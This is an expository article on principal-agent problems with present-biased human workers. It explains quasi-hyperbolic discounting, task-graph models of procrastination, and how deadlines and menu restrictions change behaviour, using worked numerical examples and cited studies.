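# Principal-agent problems with present-biased agents: how a principal can influence a time-inconsistent worker through the menu of options

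## What changes for a principal when the worker is present-biased?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants work done and another, the agent, has to put in the effort to do it. Here the agent is a worker, such as an employee writing a report or a student preparing for an exam. The usual theory assumes that the worker's preferences are consistent over time. A worker who decides on Monday that the report is worth writing on Tuesday will still think so on Tuesday, unless something new turns up.

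Many people give extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits, which economists call present bias, and so they drop plans although nothing about the plan has changed. This makes the principal's job harder, because pay that looked good enough in advance can seem too low when it is time to work. It also gives the principal a way to influence the worker that does not exist with other workers. An option on the menu (the set of options open to the worker at each point in time) can change what the worker does even if the worker never uses it.

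### The two conditions on an ordinary contract

Suppose an employer wants a report. The worker needs 10 in pay to make up for the effort of writing it, and could instead take another job that would leave a gain of 5. Accepting the employer's offer must be at least as good for the worker as taking the other job (the participation constraint), and once the worker has accepted, writing the report must be at least as good as not writing it (the incentive constraint). A flat salary of 16 meets only the participation constraint, because the worker gains more than 5 by accepting but then has no reason to write the report. A payment of 16 on delivery meets both, because writing the report leaves the worker with 16 − 10 = 6, which is more than the 5 from the other job or the 0 from not writing.

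Real contracts are harder to design because employers often cannot see effort and luck affects results. Contract theory, for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 economics prize, studies how contracts help people deal with conflicting interests (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2016). Models of present-biased workers often leave out hidden effort and luck. For example, *Principal-Agent Problems with Present-Biased Agents* (Oren and Soker, 2019) gives each task a fixed cost and lets the worker collect a fixed reward for finishing the project, so the difficulty comes from the worker's own later choices.

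### Why plans change when nothing else does

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people who make the best plan they can today, and are free to reconsider it later, will generally not follow it, even when everything turns out as they expected. Strotz assumed that the weight people give to a future date depends on its distance from the present. Under that assumption, people keep to their plans only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate. With a constant rate, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 chooses the same division in 1957 as in 1956, because the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Under any other pattern, the preferred division generally shifts as 1957 arrives.

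Most later work uses one particular pattern with two parameters, β and δ, both between 0 and 1. A payoff due now counts in full. A payoff t periods ahead is worth βδ^t of its value. If u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, the worker's total as seen from today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The parameter δ measures ordinary patience and discounts each further period of waiting by the same factor, while β measures present bias and discounts everything later relative to now. With β = 1 the formula reduces to constant discounting. With β below 1, the passing of a day can by itself shift the trade-off between two payoffs toward the earlier one. Today, the payoffs of tomorrow and the day after have weights βδ and βδ², so the later payoff counts δ times as much as the earlier one. Tomorrow their weights will be 1 and βδ, so the later payoff will count only βδ times as much.

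Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this formula in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a person's present and later selves. He called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people, who are much more impatient over short delays than over long ones.

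Many authors then set δ = 1, which leaves present bias as the only reason to care about timing. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) do this in *Doing It Now or Later* and point out that they lose little by it, since rescaling the costs and rewards brings ordinary discounting back in. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) also do it in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, but they write b = 1/β and multiply present costs by b instead of multiplying later costs by β, which leads to the same choices.

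A simple example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows the reversal. People can do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. In February, a worker with β = ½ compares 3.5 with 4, because both dates lie in the future and β discounts the hours on both equally. On April 1, the worker compares 7 with 4 and puts the work off. Any β below ⅞ produces this switch.

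The same discounting affects the two contract conditions differently. Suppose the employer's payment of 16 for the report arrives some time after the effort. On the day of signing, effort and pay both lie ahead, so a worker with β = ½ who expects to write the report values the offer at ½ × (16 − 10) = 3 and the other job at ½ × 5 = 2.5. The worker accepts the offer, as they would without the bias. On the day of writing, the effort counts in full but the pay counts half, so the worker compares 8 with 10 and does not write. To get the report, the employer has to promise at least 20. In general, for a task with effort cost c, a reward of c is enough when the worker judges the task in advance, but on the day the reward must be at least c/β. Kleinberg and Oren apply this discount even to a reward that comes right after the last step of a project.

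### A report that is always due next Saturday

A worker can also postpone the same task repeatedly. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a worker who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, so missing them lowers the worker's utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the worker writes it, so only these losses matter. Each Saturday the worker can write the report or wait, but cannot commit to a later date.

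A time-consistent worker (β = 1) writes the report on the first Saturday at a cost of 3. Now suppose that β = ½ and that the worker expects to follow any plan made today. On the first Saturday, writing costs 3, while writing next week counts as only ½ × 5 = 2.5, so the worker goes to the film and plans to write on the second Saturday. On the second Saturday, writing costs 5 and waiting a week counts as ½ × 8 = 4, so the worker waits again. On the third Saturday, writing costs 8 and waiting counts as ½ × 13 = 6.5, so the worker waits once more. The worker writes the report on the fourth Saturday, missing the best film, at a cost of 13.

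### What workers expect of themselves

The result depends on β and on what the worker believes about their future present bias. A naive worker expects to have none, while a sophisticated worker foresees it exactly. Strotz distinguished people who do not see their inconsistency from those who do, who can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Pollak developed the distinction further in 1968, and O'Donoghue and Rabin later compared the two types side by side. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes naive people as reasoning forward from today and redoing the plan each period, and sophisticated people as working back from the last period.

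A sophisticated worker with β = ½ reasons backward and sees that on the third Saturday they will choose the great film over the report, so waiting past the second Saturday means writing on the fourth. On the second Saturday, the worker therefore compares giving up 5 now with a discounted loss of ½ × 13 = 6.5, and writes. Expecting this, the worker delays on the first Saturday, because writing then means giving up 3, while waiting a week means a discounted loss of only ½ × 5 = 2.5. The worker ends up losing 5, which is more than the 3 lost by writing on the first Saturday but much less than the 13 lost by writing on the fourth.

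Most people are probably somewhere between sophisticated and naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) note that people join Christmas savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics, which makes sense only for someone who expects to give in otherwise. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. To cover such cases, *Choice and Procrastination* added a third parameter, β̂ ("beta-hat"), the worker's prediction of their future β. A sophisticated worker has β̂ = β, and a naive worker has β̂ = 1. A partially naive worker has a β̂ between these values, and so knows about the bias but underestimates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that the worker is certain of β̂ and does not correct it with experience. They defend this by arguing that people who come to recognize their general weakness still tend to underestimate it in a particular case.

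Applied to the two examples, with β = ½ for every biased worker, the definitions give the following.

| Worker | β̂ | Accepts 16 on delivery? | Writes it once signed up? | Saturday of the four-week report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | 1 | yes | yes | first |
| Naive | 1 | yes | no | fourth |
| Partially naive | 0.7 | yes | no | fourth |
| Partially naive | 0.6 | no | no | second |
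| Sophisticated | 0.5 | no | no | second |

The contract for 16 fails with every biased worker, but for different reasons. The naive worker signs, turns down the other job, never writes the report and ends with nothing. The sophisticated worker predicts this and takes the other job. The incentive constraint fails with the first and the participation constraint with the second, although their preferences are identical. Partially naive workers sign only if they expect the pay to be enough to make them write the report on the day. One who expects to value the pay at 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 signs, because that is more than 10, while one who expects to value it at 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 takes the other job.

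### Why unused options start to matter

For a time-consistent worker who knows all the costs and rewards, the menu matters only through the option the worker takes. Such a worker ranks the options the same way at every date, so the principal changes nothing by removing or adding a lower-ranked option. A new option makes a difference only if the worker ranks it first, and then the worker carries it out. O'Donoghue and Rabin state this in their 1999 paper as independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it holds for any time-consistent preferences, even ones that discount some periods more heavily than others.

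A principal can still influence a time-consistent worker by removing the option the worker would have taken, or by adding a better one, as pay does. But as Kleinberg and Oren observe, removing options can never help that worker.

The condition about knowledge is needed because an unused option can affect even a time-consistent worker who lacks some information. Workers who are unsure about next month may value an open option that they later leave unused, and Strotz thought this was why people do not bind themselves more often. An employer who offers an extension may also reveal that the task is harder than it looked.

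Present bias breaks the argument even when the worker knows everything, because the worker's ranking of the options changes over time. Suppose the employer rules out the third of the naive worker's four Saturdays. On the first Saturday the worker still waits, because writing that day costs 3 and writing on the second counts as only 2.5. On the second Saturday the only later date is the fourth, which counts as 6.5, so the worker writes the report at a cost of 5. The worker never used the third Saturday when it was available, but having it on the menu delayed the report by two weeks and raised its cost to 13, because on the second Saturday the worker could still plan to write on the third.

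Sophisticated workers also respond to options that they leave unused, but differently. Suppose the employer first wants the report by the second Saturday. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated worker compares 3 with ½ × 5 = 2.5, waits, and writes on the second. Now suppose the employer extends the deadline to the third Saturday. The worker foresees that on the second Saturday they would wait again, because ½ × 8 = 4 is less than 5. Waiting today therefore means writing on the third Saturday, which counts today as 4. That is more than 3, so the worker writes at once. The extension brings the report forward by a week, even though the worker never uses it. A naive worker given the same extension writes on the third Saturday. The economist David Freeman has shown more generally that an extra opportunity that goes unused can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish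 earlier.

Even a slight present bias can make an unchosen option affect what a person chooses. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved in 1999 that for every β below 1, and for both naive and sophisticated people, there is some schedule of costs and rewards in which removing an unchosen option changes the choice. They were looking for evidence that could reveal time inconsistency, and this test works even on naive people, who would never pay for a device to restrain themselves.

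The same failure lets the principal influence the worker through the menu of options. The principal can remove options, by setting a deadline or forbidding a shortcut, and can add options that the worker will plan to take but never will. The principal can also charge for some options, for example with a fee for delay, or attach rewards to others. The principal can split a large task into smaller ones, so that the worker faces less effort at any one time. Oren and Soker study removal in a model that represents the project as a graph and lets the principal decide which tasks stay open. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for Procrastinators*, study how a principal who is harmed by delay should set incentives.

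## How does a present-biased worker move through a project with many steps?

The worker with the four-week report had a single task and only had to choose when to do it. Many projects have several tasks and more than one way to finish, and a worker can change course at any point. Kleinberg and Oren represent such a project as a graph, and much of the later research on steering present-biased workers builds on their model.

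### The rules of the model

In a task graph, points stand for states of progress, and the arrows between them stand for tasks, each with a cost. The worker starts at a point s and collects a reward r on reaching the goal t. Arrows never lead back to a point that the worker has already left. In the four-week report, each Saturday is a point, with a zero-cost arrow to the next Saturday and an arrow to the goal whose cost is that of missing that week's film. The last Saturday has only the arrow to the goal.

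At every point, the worker goes through the same steps:

1. The worker looks at all routes from the current point to the goal and works out the perceived cost of each. This is the cost of the next task in full, plus β times the cost of all later tasks. For a route whose tasks cost c₁, c₂, …, cₘ, it is c₁ + β(c₂ + … + cₘ).
2. The worker picks the route with the lowest perceived cost, and settles ties by some fixed rule.
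3. If even that perceived cost exceeds βr, the worker quits. Quitting avoids all further costs but gives up the reward, and the worker cannot recover the effort already spent.
4. Otherwise the worker does the first task on the chosen route, and only that one. At the next point the worker starts again from step 1, and the earlier plan has no hold.

The worker discounts the reward by β on the last step too, so they will complete a last task with cost c only if the reward is at least c/β.

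Since every route ends at the same reward, the reward affects only whether the worker carries on, not which route the worker prefers. The smallest reward that gets the worker to the goal is therefore the highest perceived cost along the path the worker would take if quitting were impossible, divided by β.

### A doctoral student who keeps changing plans

Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, use the example of a doctoral student who can earn the degree through different combinations of research projects. The student has β = 1/3 and values the degree at r = 24, and so quits if the perceived cost ever exceeds 8. The projects have these costs:

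| Arrow | s–a | a–b | b–c | c–t | a–d | d–t | d–e | e–t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

There are three routes to the degree. The route s-a-b-c-t costs 12, s-a-d-t costs 13, and s-a-d-e-t costs 17. The table gives the perceived remaining cost of each route as the student moves along.

| Student is at | Through b and c | Through d only | Through d and e | Next point |
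| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 6 + (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 8 | 6 + (1 + 6)/3 = 8⅓ | 6 + (1 + 3 + 7)/3 = 9⅔ | a |
| a | 2 + (2 + 2)/3 = 3⅓ | 1 + 6/3 = 3 | 1 + (3 + 7)/3 = 4⅓ | d |
| d | not available | 6 | 3 + 7/3 = 5⅓ | e |
| e | not available | not available | 7 | t |

At s, the best-looking plan has a perceived cost of exactly 8, which does not exceed the threshold, so the student starts, intending to continue through b and c. At a, going to d instead saves 1 today and adds 2 to the later work. The student counts that 2 as only ⅔, so they go to d, planning to finish with the project that costs 6. At d, going through e saves 3 today and adds 7 later, which counts as only 2⅓, so the student changes plans again and goes to e. At e, the only remaining project costs 7, which is below 8, so the student finishes.

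The degree ends up costing the student 17, when the original plan would have cost 12. The student knew all the costs from the beginning, and each change of plan looked like an improvement at the time.

The smallest reward that gets the student to finish is 24, because the highest perceived cost along the way is 8 and 8 ÷ ⅓ = 24. A time-consistent student would finish for a reward of 12.

Students with other values of β may take other routes. At a, a student prefers d if 1 + 6β < 2 + 4β, or β < ½. At d, a student prefers e if 3 + 7β < 6, or β < 3/7. If the reward is high enough to keep everyone going, students with β above ½ take the route with the least total effort, those between 3/7 and ½ spend 13 units of effort, and those below 3/7 spend 17. Kleinberg and Oren proved that, over all values of β, the number of different routes workers take never exceeds the number of arrows in the graph.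 A principal whose workers differ in their degree of bias therefore has a limited number of behaviours to consider.

### Quitting partway

Unlike the doctoral student, who wastes effort but gets the degree, a worker can also put in effort and get nothing for it. Kleinberg and Oren show this with two tasks in a row, the first costing 1 and the second 4, with a reward of 7 and β = ½. The worker values the future reward at ½ × 7 = 3.5 and quits if the perceived cost exceeds that. At the start, the perceived cost is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, so the worker does the first task. The second task then counts at its full cost of 4, so the worker quits. The worker has lost 1, but would have gained 7 − 5 = 2 by finishing.

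With a reward below 6, the worker never starts the project, and with a reward of 8 or more, the worker finishes it. With a reward of at least 6 but less than 8, the worker starts but quits after getting closer to the goal, because the hard task has moved from the future into the present. That worker would have been better off with a reward below 6.

The order of the tasks matters too. If the task that costs 4 came first, the perceived cost at the start would be 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.5, and the worker would need a reward of 9 to begin. But any worker who began would also finish, since only the easy task would remain.

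### How much effort the bias can waste

The best-known example of harmful delay comes from the economist George Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). While living in India, Akerlof had to send a box of clothes to the United States for Joseph Stiglitz, a fellow economist who had left them behind on a visit. Akerlof expected the job to take a whole working day and put it off for more than eight months, according to Rediff's *The Nobel Prize and the India connection* (2013).

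Suppose sending a box costs 10 once and each day of delay costs 1. A worker with β = ½ compares 10 for sending it today with 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 for sending it tomorrow, and waits. The comparison is the same every day, so the worker waits until the last possible day. If that is 30 days later, the total cost is 40 instead of 10. In general, the worker keeps waiting if x + βc < c, where c is the cost of sending the box and x is the cost of a day's delay. With these numbers, everyone with β below 0.9 waits until the end, so a mild bias raises the total cost as much as a severe one.

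Kleinberg and Oren measure the waste by the cost ratio, the cost of the worker's route divided by the cost of the least costly route. For this measure, they assume that the worker cannot quit before reaching the goal. The cost ratio is 17/12, or about 1.4, for the doctoral student and 4 for the box.

The ratio can grow much faster if the cost of finishing rises by a constant factor each day. Suppose that waiting has no cost, and that finishing costs 1 today, μ tomorrow, μ² the day after and so on, with μ less than 1/β. On day j, finishing costs μ^j, while finishing the next day counts as βμ^(j+1). The second number is always smaller because βμ is less than 1, so the worker waits until the last day, n, and finishes at a cost of μ^n instead of 1. With β = ½ and μ = 1.5, a delay of ten days multiplies the cost by about 58, and a delay of twenty days by more than 3,300. The naive worker in the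 four-week report example kept waiting for the same reason, since each film is worth less than twice as much as the one before.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that every large graph with a very high cost ratio contains a large copy of Akerlof's situation. That situation corresponds to a graph called a fan, which has a row of k points with a link from each to the next and a link from each to one shared point, the goal. A larger graph contains a fan if it can be turned into one by ignoring the direction of the arrows, dropping points and arrows, and merging connected groups of points into single points. For any number λ above 1, a large enough graph with n points and a cost ratio above λ^n contains a fan whose row has at least εn points, where the fraction ε depends on λ and β but not on the graph.

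The proof uses a limit on how much worse the worker's position can get in one step. Let d(v) be the true cost of the cheapest route from point v to the goal. A worker moves from v to w, at cost c(v,w), only if c(v,w) + βd(w) is at most d(v), since otherwise the cheapest route from v would have looked better. So d(w) is at most d(v)/β. To get exponentially far from the goal, the worker must pass through many stages, each at most 1/β times as far away as the one before. At each stage, the worker passed up a cheaper route to the goal. These untaken routes and the worker's own path form the fan.

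A large fan does not have to cause waste, because waste also depends on the costs. If each day of delay cost 6 instead of 1, a worker with β = ½ would compare 10 for sending the box now with 6 + 5 = 11 for waiting a day, and would send it at once.

*Computational Issues in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact limit on the cost ratio. For any k above 1, if a graph contains no fan with k points in its row, the ratio is at most β^(2−k), and a fan with k − 1 points can reach this limit. The graph of the four-week report has four points in its row and no room for five, so the ratio for a worker with β = ½ is at most 2³ = 8. In the doctoral student's graph, the longest row has three points (a, d and e, each with its own way to t), so the limit for β = 1/3 is 3² = 9.

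The student's ratio of 1.4 is far below that, but the same arrows with different costs could produce a ratio close to it. If a–b costs 1, d–t costs 2.9, e–t costs 8.6 and everything else is free, the cheapest route costs 1, but the student ends up taking one that costs 8.6.

Such extreme waste needs a project in which finishing takes more effort the longer the worker puts it off. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies projects without this feature. For example, a person wants to learn a set of concepts by reading books that each cover some of them. The person picks the reading list that seems to take the least effort, reads the easiest book on it, and then draws up a new list. Fomin and colleagues prove that a worker who takes k steps on such a project spends at most k times the minimum effort. Reading a book never makes the rest of the job harder, so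 at each step the worker can still finish with no more than the original minimum effort, and the next book on the chosen list never takes more than that either. They also show that a present-biased worker who collects gains instead of exerting effort always gets at least β times the best possible total.

### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and Oren deliberately model a simple worker who is naive, knows all costs in advance, and has the same β at every point and a δ of 1. Real doctoral students rarely know how much work a project will take, and they often change plans because they learn something. The model excludes such reasons so that any change of plan must come from the bias.

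*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), by Kleinberg, Oren and Manish Raghavan, adapts the graph to workers who foresee their bias. Their *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) adapts it to workers who are reluctant to waste effort already spent.

When β is constant, a small difference in its value can sharply change the predicted behavior. In the box example, a worker with β = 0.89 waits until the last day, while one with β = 0.91 sends the box immediately. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) instead draws a new β at random at each step. If β is above 0.9 on one day in five, the worker sends the box after an average delay of about four days, provided the last day is far enough off. The worst-case cost ratio can then be exponential or constant, depending on the distribution of β.

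Research on steering workers through graphs still often uses the original rules, as Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) do in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*.

### Work that a worker can divide freely

A graph is a clumsy way to describe work that can be done in any amount each day, such as writing or exercising. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2024) keeps Kleinberg and Oren's decision rule but lets progress be any number. The worker has T periods to reach a goal and receives a reward for reaching it. Making progress Δ in one period takes effort Δ^α, with α above 1, so cramming takes more total effort than steady work. When α = 2, the worker does a share β/(T − t + β) of the remaining work in period t.

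Suppose a ten-page report is due in ten days and α = 2. A time-consistent worker writes a page a day, at a total cost of 10. A worker with β = ½ writes about half a page on the first day and gradually speeds up. If this worker keeps going, about 2.8 pages are left for the last day.

With a reward of 12, the worker quits when the perceived cost of finishing exceeds 6. That cost is about 5.3 on the first day, so the worker starts. After eight days the worker has written 5.7 pages. The best plan for the rest is 1.4 pages on the ninth day and 2.8 on the tenth. This has a perceived cost of 2.01 + ½ × 8.05 = 6.04, so the worker gives up. This worker needs a reward of just over 16 to finish the report, while the time-consistent worker needs only 10.

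Akagi and colleagues show that workers quit partway only if β is below a threshold, which depends on α and the number of periods. Workers with a β above it either finish or never start, whatever the goal and reward. A β of 1/e (about 0.37) or less is always below the threshold. In a task graph, by contrast, even a slight bias can make a worker quit partway if the last task takes a great deal of effort. Workers who can divide the work freely avoid this, because a slight bias leaves only a little extra work for the last day.

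In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) extended the formula to δ below 1. They object that with δ = 1 a worker values a reward in 365 days as much as one in 5 days. They found that a lower δ tends to make a present-biased worker more likely to quit partway, although no value of δ does so when β = 1. As O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out, one can still rescale costs and rewards to absorb ordinary discounting, but this turns equally hard tasks into ones that get lighter over time, and it shrinks the reward. A result about equal tasks with δ = 1 therefore may not apply when δ is below 1.

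All these versions divide time into steps, and the modeller must choose their length. Long steps hide what happens within them, and very short ones take a lot of computation. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, 2025) treats time as continuous. At each instant the worker finds the plan with the lowest perceived cost for all the remaining time, follows it for that instant only, and then plans again. The paper derives the worker's path for constant-rate discounting and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a payoff after a delay of s by 1/(1 + ks), where a larger k means more impatience. *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Akagi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider family of discount functions that includes both, and works out when the worker finishes, never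 starts, or quits partway.

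## Why can taking options away help a worker finish?

A principal can keep a worker from quitting by raising the reward, but removing an option is often cheaper. Present-biased workers put work off because they can plan to do it later, and a restriction can rule out that plan. The remaining work must still look worth doing to the worker at every point, or the restriction will make the worker quit.

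### An intermediate deadline in a three-week course

Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two small projects during a three-week course. Attending classes takes 1 unit of effort a week. The week's total rises to 4 if the student also does one project and 9 if the student does both. The reward for completing the course is 16 and β = ½, so the student drops out if the perceived effort exceeds 8.

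In the first week, the student plans to wait and then do one project in each of the other two weeks, because this plan has the lowest perceived cost, 1 + ½ × (4 + 4) = 5. In the second week, doing one project now and one later has a perceived cost of 4 + ½ × 4 = 6, while leaving both for the last week has a perceived cost of 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so the student waits again. In the last week, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than 8, so the student drops out and gets nothing for the two weeks of classes already attended.

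Now suppose that the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week. The student still waits in the first week. In the second week the student can no longer put off both projects, and does one at a perceived cost of 6. The student finishes the other in the last week at a cost of 4. The course costs 9 in total, so the student gains 7 instead of losing 2.

Without the deadline, the instructor would have to raise the reward to 18 to get the student to finish the last week's work, and the student would spend 11 units of effort instead of 9. With the deadline, a reward of 12 would be enough, because the student's perceived cost never rises above 6. A time-consistent student would finish for a reward of 9, with or without the deadline.

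A stricter deadline can do harm. If both projects were due in the first week, the student would perceive a cost of 9 + ½ × (1 + 1) = 10 at the start and would never begin.

### How late a deadline can be

*Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives an example in which Alice's family promises her 1 euro for washing the car. The car gets dirtier every day, so washing it on day i costs i/50, while waiting costs nothing. With β = 1/3, Alice values the reward at 1/3 until she has it.

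On day 1, washing the car takes an effort of 0.02, while washing it on day 2 counts as ⅓ × 0.04, or about 0.013, so Alice waits. She keeps putting it off for the same reason. On day 50, even washing it tomorrow counts as ⅓ × 51/50 = 0.34, which is more than the reward is worth to her, so she gives up. She could have earned a euro on day 1 for an effort of 0.02.

If the family sets a deadline on day 16, Alice waits until then, as before. Washing the car that day takes effort 16/50 = 0.32, slightly less than 1/3, so she does it. With a deadline on day 17, the effort would be 0.34 and she would give up, so day 16 is the latest deadline that works. Any earlier deadline works too and saves Alice effort, because she still washes the car on the last possible day.

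The family could also rely on money alone, but this would be expensive. Alice prefers to wait until the last day she can do the job, however large the reward. If that is day 100, washing the car will take an effort of 2, and the reward has to be at least 6 euros. With the deadline on day 16, 0.96 euros is enough.

### Deleting one project from the doctorate

A principal may also want to remove an option because it leads the worker to the wrong task. The doctoral student from the earlier example quits if the perceived cost exceeds 8. Left alone, the student ends up taking the route s-a-d-e-t, which costs 17. Belova and colleagues suppose that the student's advisor cares most about the project d–t, which the student never does.

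The advisor can help the student finish with less effort by removing only the project d–e. The student still starts the doctorate planning to go through b and c, and switches to d at a, as before. At d, the only remaining way to finish is the project the advisor wants. It costs 6, which is below 8, so the student does it and earns the degree for 13 units of effort instead of 17. If the advisor left only the route s-a-d-t, the student would not start, because that route has a perceived cost of 8⅓ at s.

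An advisor who only wanted to spare the student effort would remove a–d instead. The student would then follow the original plan through b and c, which takes 12 units of effort. The best restriction therefore depends on what the principal wants, and in a large project it can be very hard to compute.

### Deadlines when the principal cannot see the costs

In these examples, everyone knows in advance how much effort each task will take. In practice, the same task can be easy one day and hard the next, so waiting can be sensible. A principal who sees only that the work is late cannot tell whether the worker had a good reason.

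In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin study a worker who must complete a task whose cost varies at random, while each delay harms the principal. It is efficient for the worker to do the task when its cost is low and wait when it is high. The principal chooses how pay depends on the completion date.

A made-up example with two workers illustrates the difficulty. Ana's task costs 4 on a good day and 12 on a bad day, with equal probability. Ben's task costs 20 every day. Each day of delay costs the principal 1. Ben should do the task at once. Ana should wait on bad days, because the expected total cost of waiting is 6 (4 for the work, 1 for the first day of delay and an average of 1 for further delay), compared with 12 for working that day.

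If both workers are time-consistent, the principal can charge each 1 for every day of delay. They then bear the whole cost of waiting, so they choose the efficient day, and the principal does not need to know anything about their tasks.

Now suppose both are naive with β = ½, and the fee comes out of their later pay. Even on a good day, Ana compares 4 with ½ × (1 + 5) = 3 and waits. Ben compares 20 with ½ × (1 + 20) = 10.5 and also waits. A principal who knew their costs could fix this by charging each a different fee. A fee of 3 a day makes Ana work on good days, because waiting then counts as ½ × (3 + 7) = 5, and she still waits on bad days. Ben needs a fee of at least 20.

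A principal who cannot tell Ana from Ben cannot find one fee that suits both. A fee of 3 leaves Ben waiting forever. A fee of 21 gets Ben to work, but it also makes Ana work on bad days. She expects to do the task tomorrow whatever the day is like, at an average cost of 8, so waiting counts as ½ × (21 + 8) = 14.5, which is more than the 12 it costs her to work on a bad day. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a principal who knows how likely each cost is can always achieve full efficiency. If only the worker knows this, the principal can still achieve it with time-consistent workers, but often not with procrastinators.

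The principal can do better with a fee that rises, such as 3 for each of the first five days of delay and 21 for each day after that. Someone like Ana has a 97 percent chance of at least one good day in the first five, and she does the task when one comes. Anyone still waiting on the sixth day is probably like Ben, and the higher fee gets him to work. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the best scheme for procrastinators typically raises the penalty for delay over time.

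A deadline is an extreme case of such a scheme, in which waiting is free until a date and very costly after it. It is cruder than a rising fee because, with no charge for early delay, Ana would let good days go by in the first weeks, expecting another one, and might face a bad day at the end.

### What a restriction costs when circumstances change

A strict deadline can also make a worker fail who would otherwise have finished. Suppose the reward for the three-week course is 20, so the student quits only if the perceived cost exceeds 10. Without an intermediate deadline, the student does both projects in the last week for 9 and finishes. With the deadline, the student spreads the projects out and saves 2 units of effort. But if the student falls ill in the second week and a project that week would cost 12, the perceived cost of meeting the deadline is 12 + ½ × 4 = 14, and the student drops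 out, whereas without the deadline the student would have waited out the illness and finished.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this trade-off for saving in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. A person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. The urgency of spending now is measured by θ, which the person learns only at the moment of choice and nobody else can check. In advance, the person wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later. At the moment of choice, the person instead maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), with β < 1, and so spends too much. The principal has the preferences the person had before the choice, and decides which divisions of the money to leave available.

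Others cannot verify θ, so every option that helps people with urgent needs also tempts people without such needs. If others could verify it, the principal could prescribe the right amount for each case, much as a university grants an extension to a student with a medical certificate.

A minimum-savings rule requires people to save at least a certain amount but lets them save more. Suppose a person divides 100 between spending and saving, with β = 0.75, needs θ uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, and logarithmic U and W. The ideal ratio of spending to saving, judged in advance, is θ, but the person's actual choice is θ/β. The best minimum is about 45.5.

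| Need today (θ) | Ideal saving, judged in advance | Saving with free choice | Saving with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 42.9 | 45.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 33.3 | 45.5 |

The rule does nothing for people with small needs, who still save too little. It helps those with ordinary needs and makes those with the most urgent needs save more than is good for them. The minimum of 45.5 best balances these effects. It restricts everyone with θ above 0.9, and their average need of 1.2 equals the ratio of spending to saving it gives them, 54.5 to 45.5.

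Amador and colleagues found that the principal should give everyone above some level of need the same option. With β = 0.75, a person with θ above 1.125 wants to spend more than would be justified in advance for even the greatest possible need. The principal therefore learns nothing useful from choices in that range and has no reason to allow them. When the bias is stronger, the minimum saving should be higher. In the example, the minimum is about 42 with β = 0.9. With β = ½ it is 50, and everyone saves the same amount regardless of need.

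A simple minimum is the best arrangement only if more urgent needs (higher θ) do not become rare too quickly. With β = 0.75, a 1 percent rise in θ must not lower the density of people with that need by more than about 5 percent, for all θ up to the level where the minimum starts to bind. Otherwise the principal can do better with a more complicated set of options. Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best arrangement can include options that waste some of the money even when there are only two possible levels of need, and that this waste can fall on people with the most urgent need.

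Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to minimum-schooling laws, where a paternalistic principal disagrees with the person's preferences. An intermediate deadline is similar because it requires a minimum amount of work by a certain date and lets the worker do more.

### Experiments with deadlines

The best-known evidence that deadlines help comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In its first main study, 99 professionals in two sections of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to write three short papers. One section had fixed deadlines at the end of each third of the course. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines in advance and lost 1 percent of a paper's grade for each day they were late. The section with fixed deadlines averaged 88.76, compared with 85.67 for the other section, and scored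 86 on a final project, compared with 77.

This study compared two kinds of deadline and had no group without intermediate deadlines. It also assigned each kind to a whole section, so other differences between the sections could have contributed to the result. When the comparison included only those students in the second section who had chosen evenly spaced deadlines, the gap in grades was 59 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that the timing of the deadlines mattered more than who had set them.

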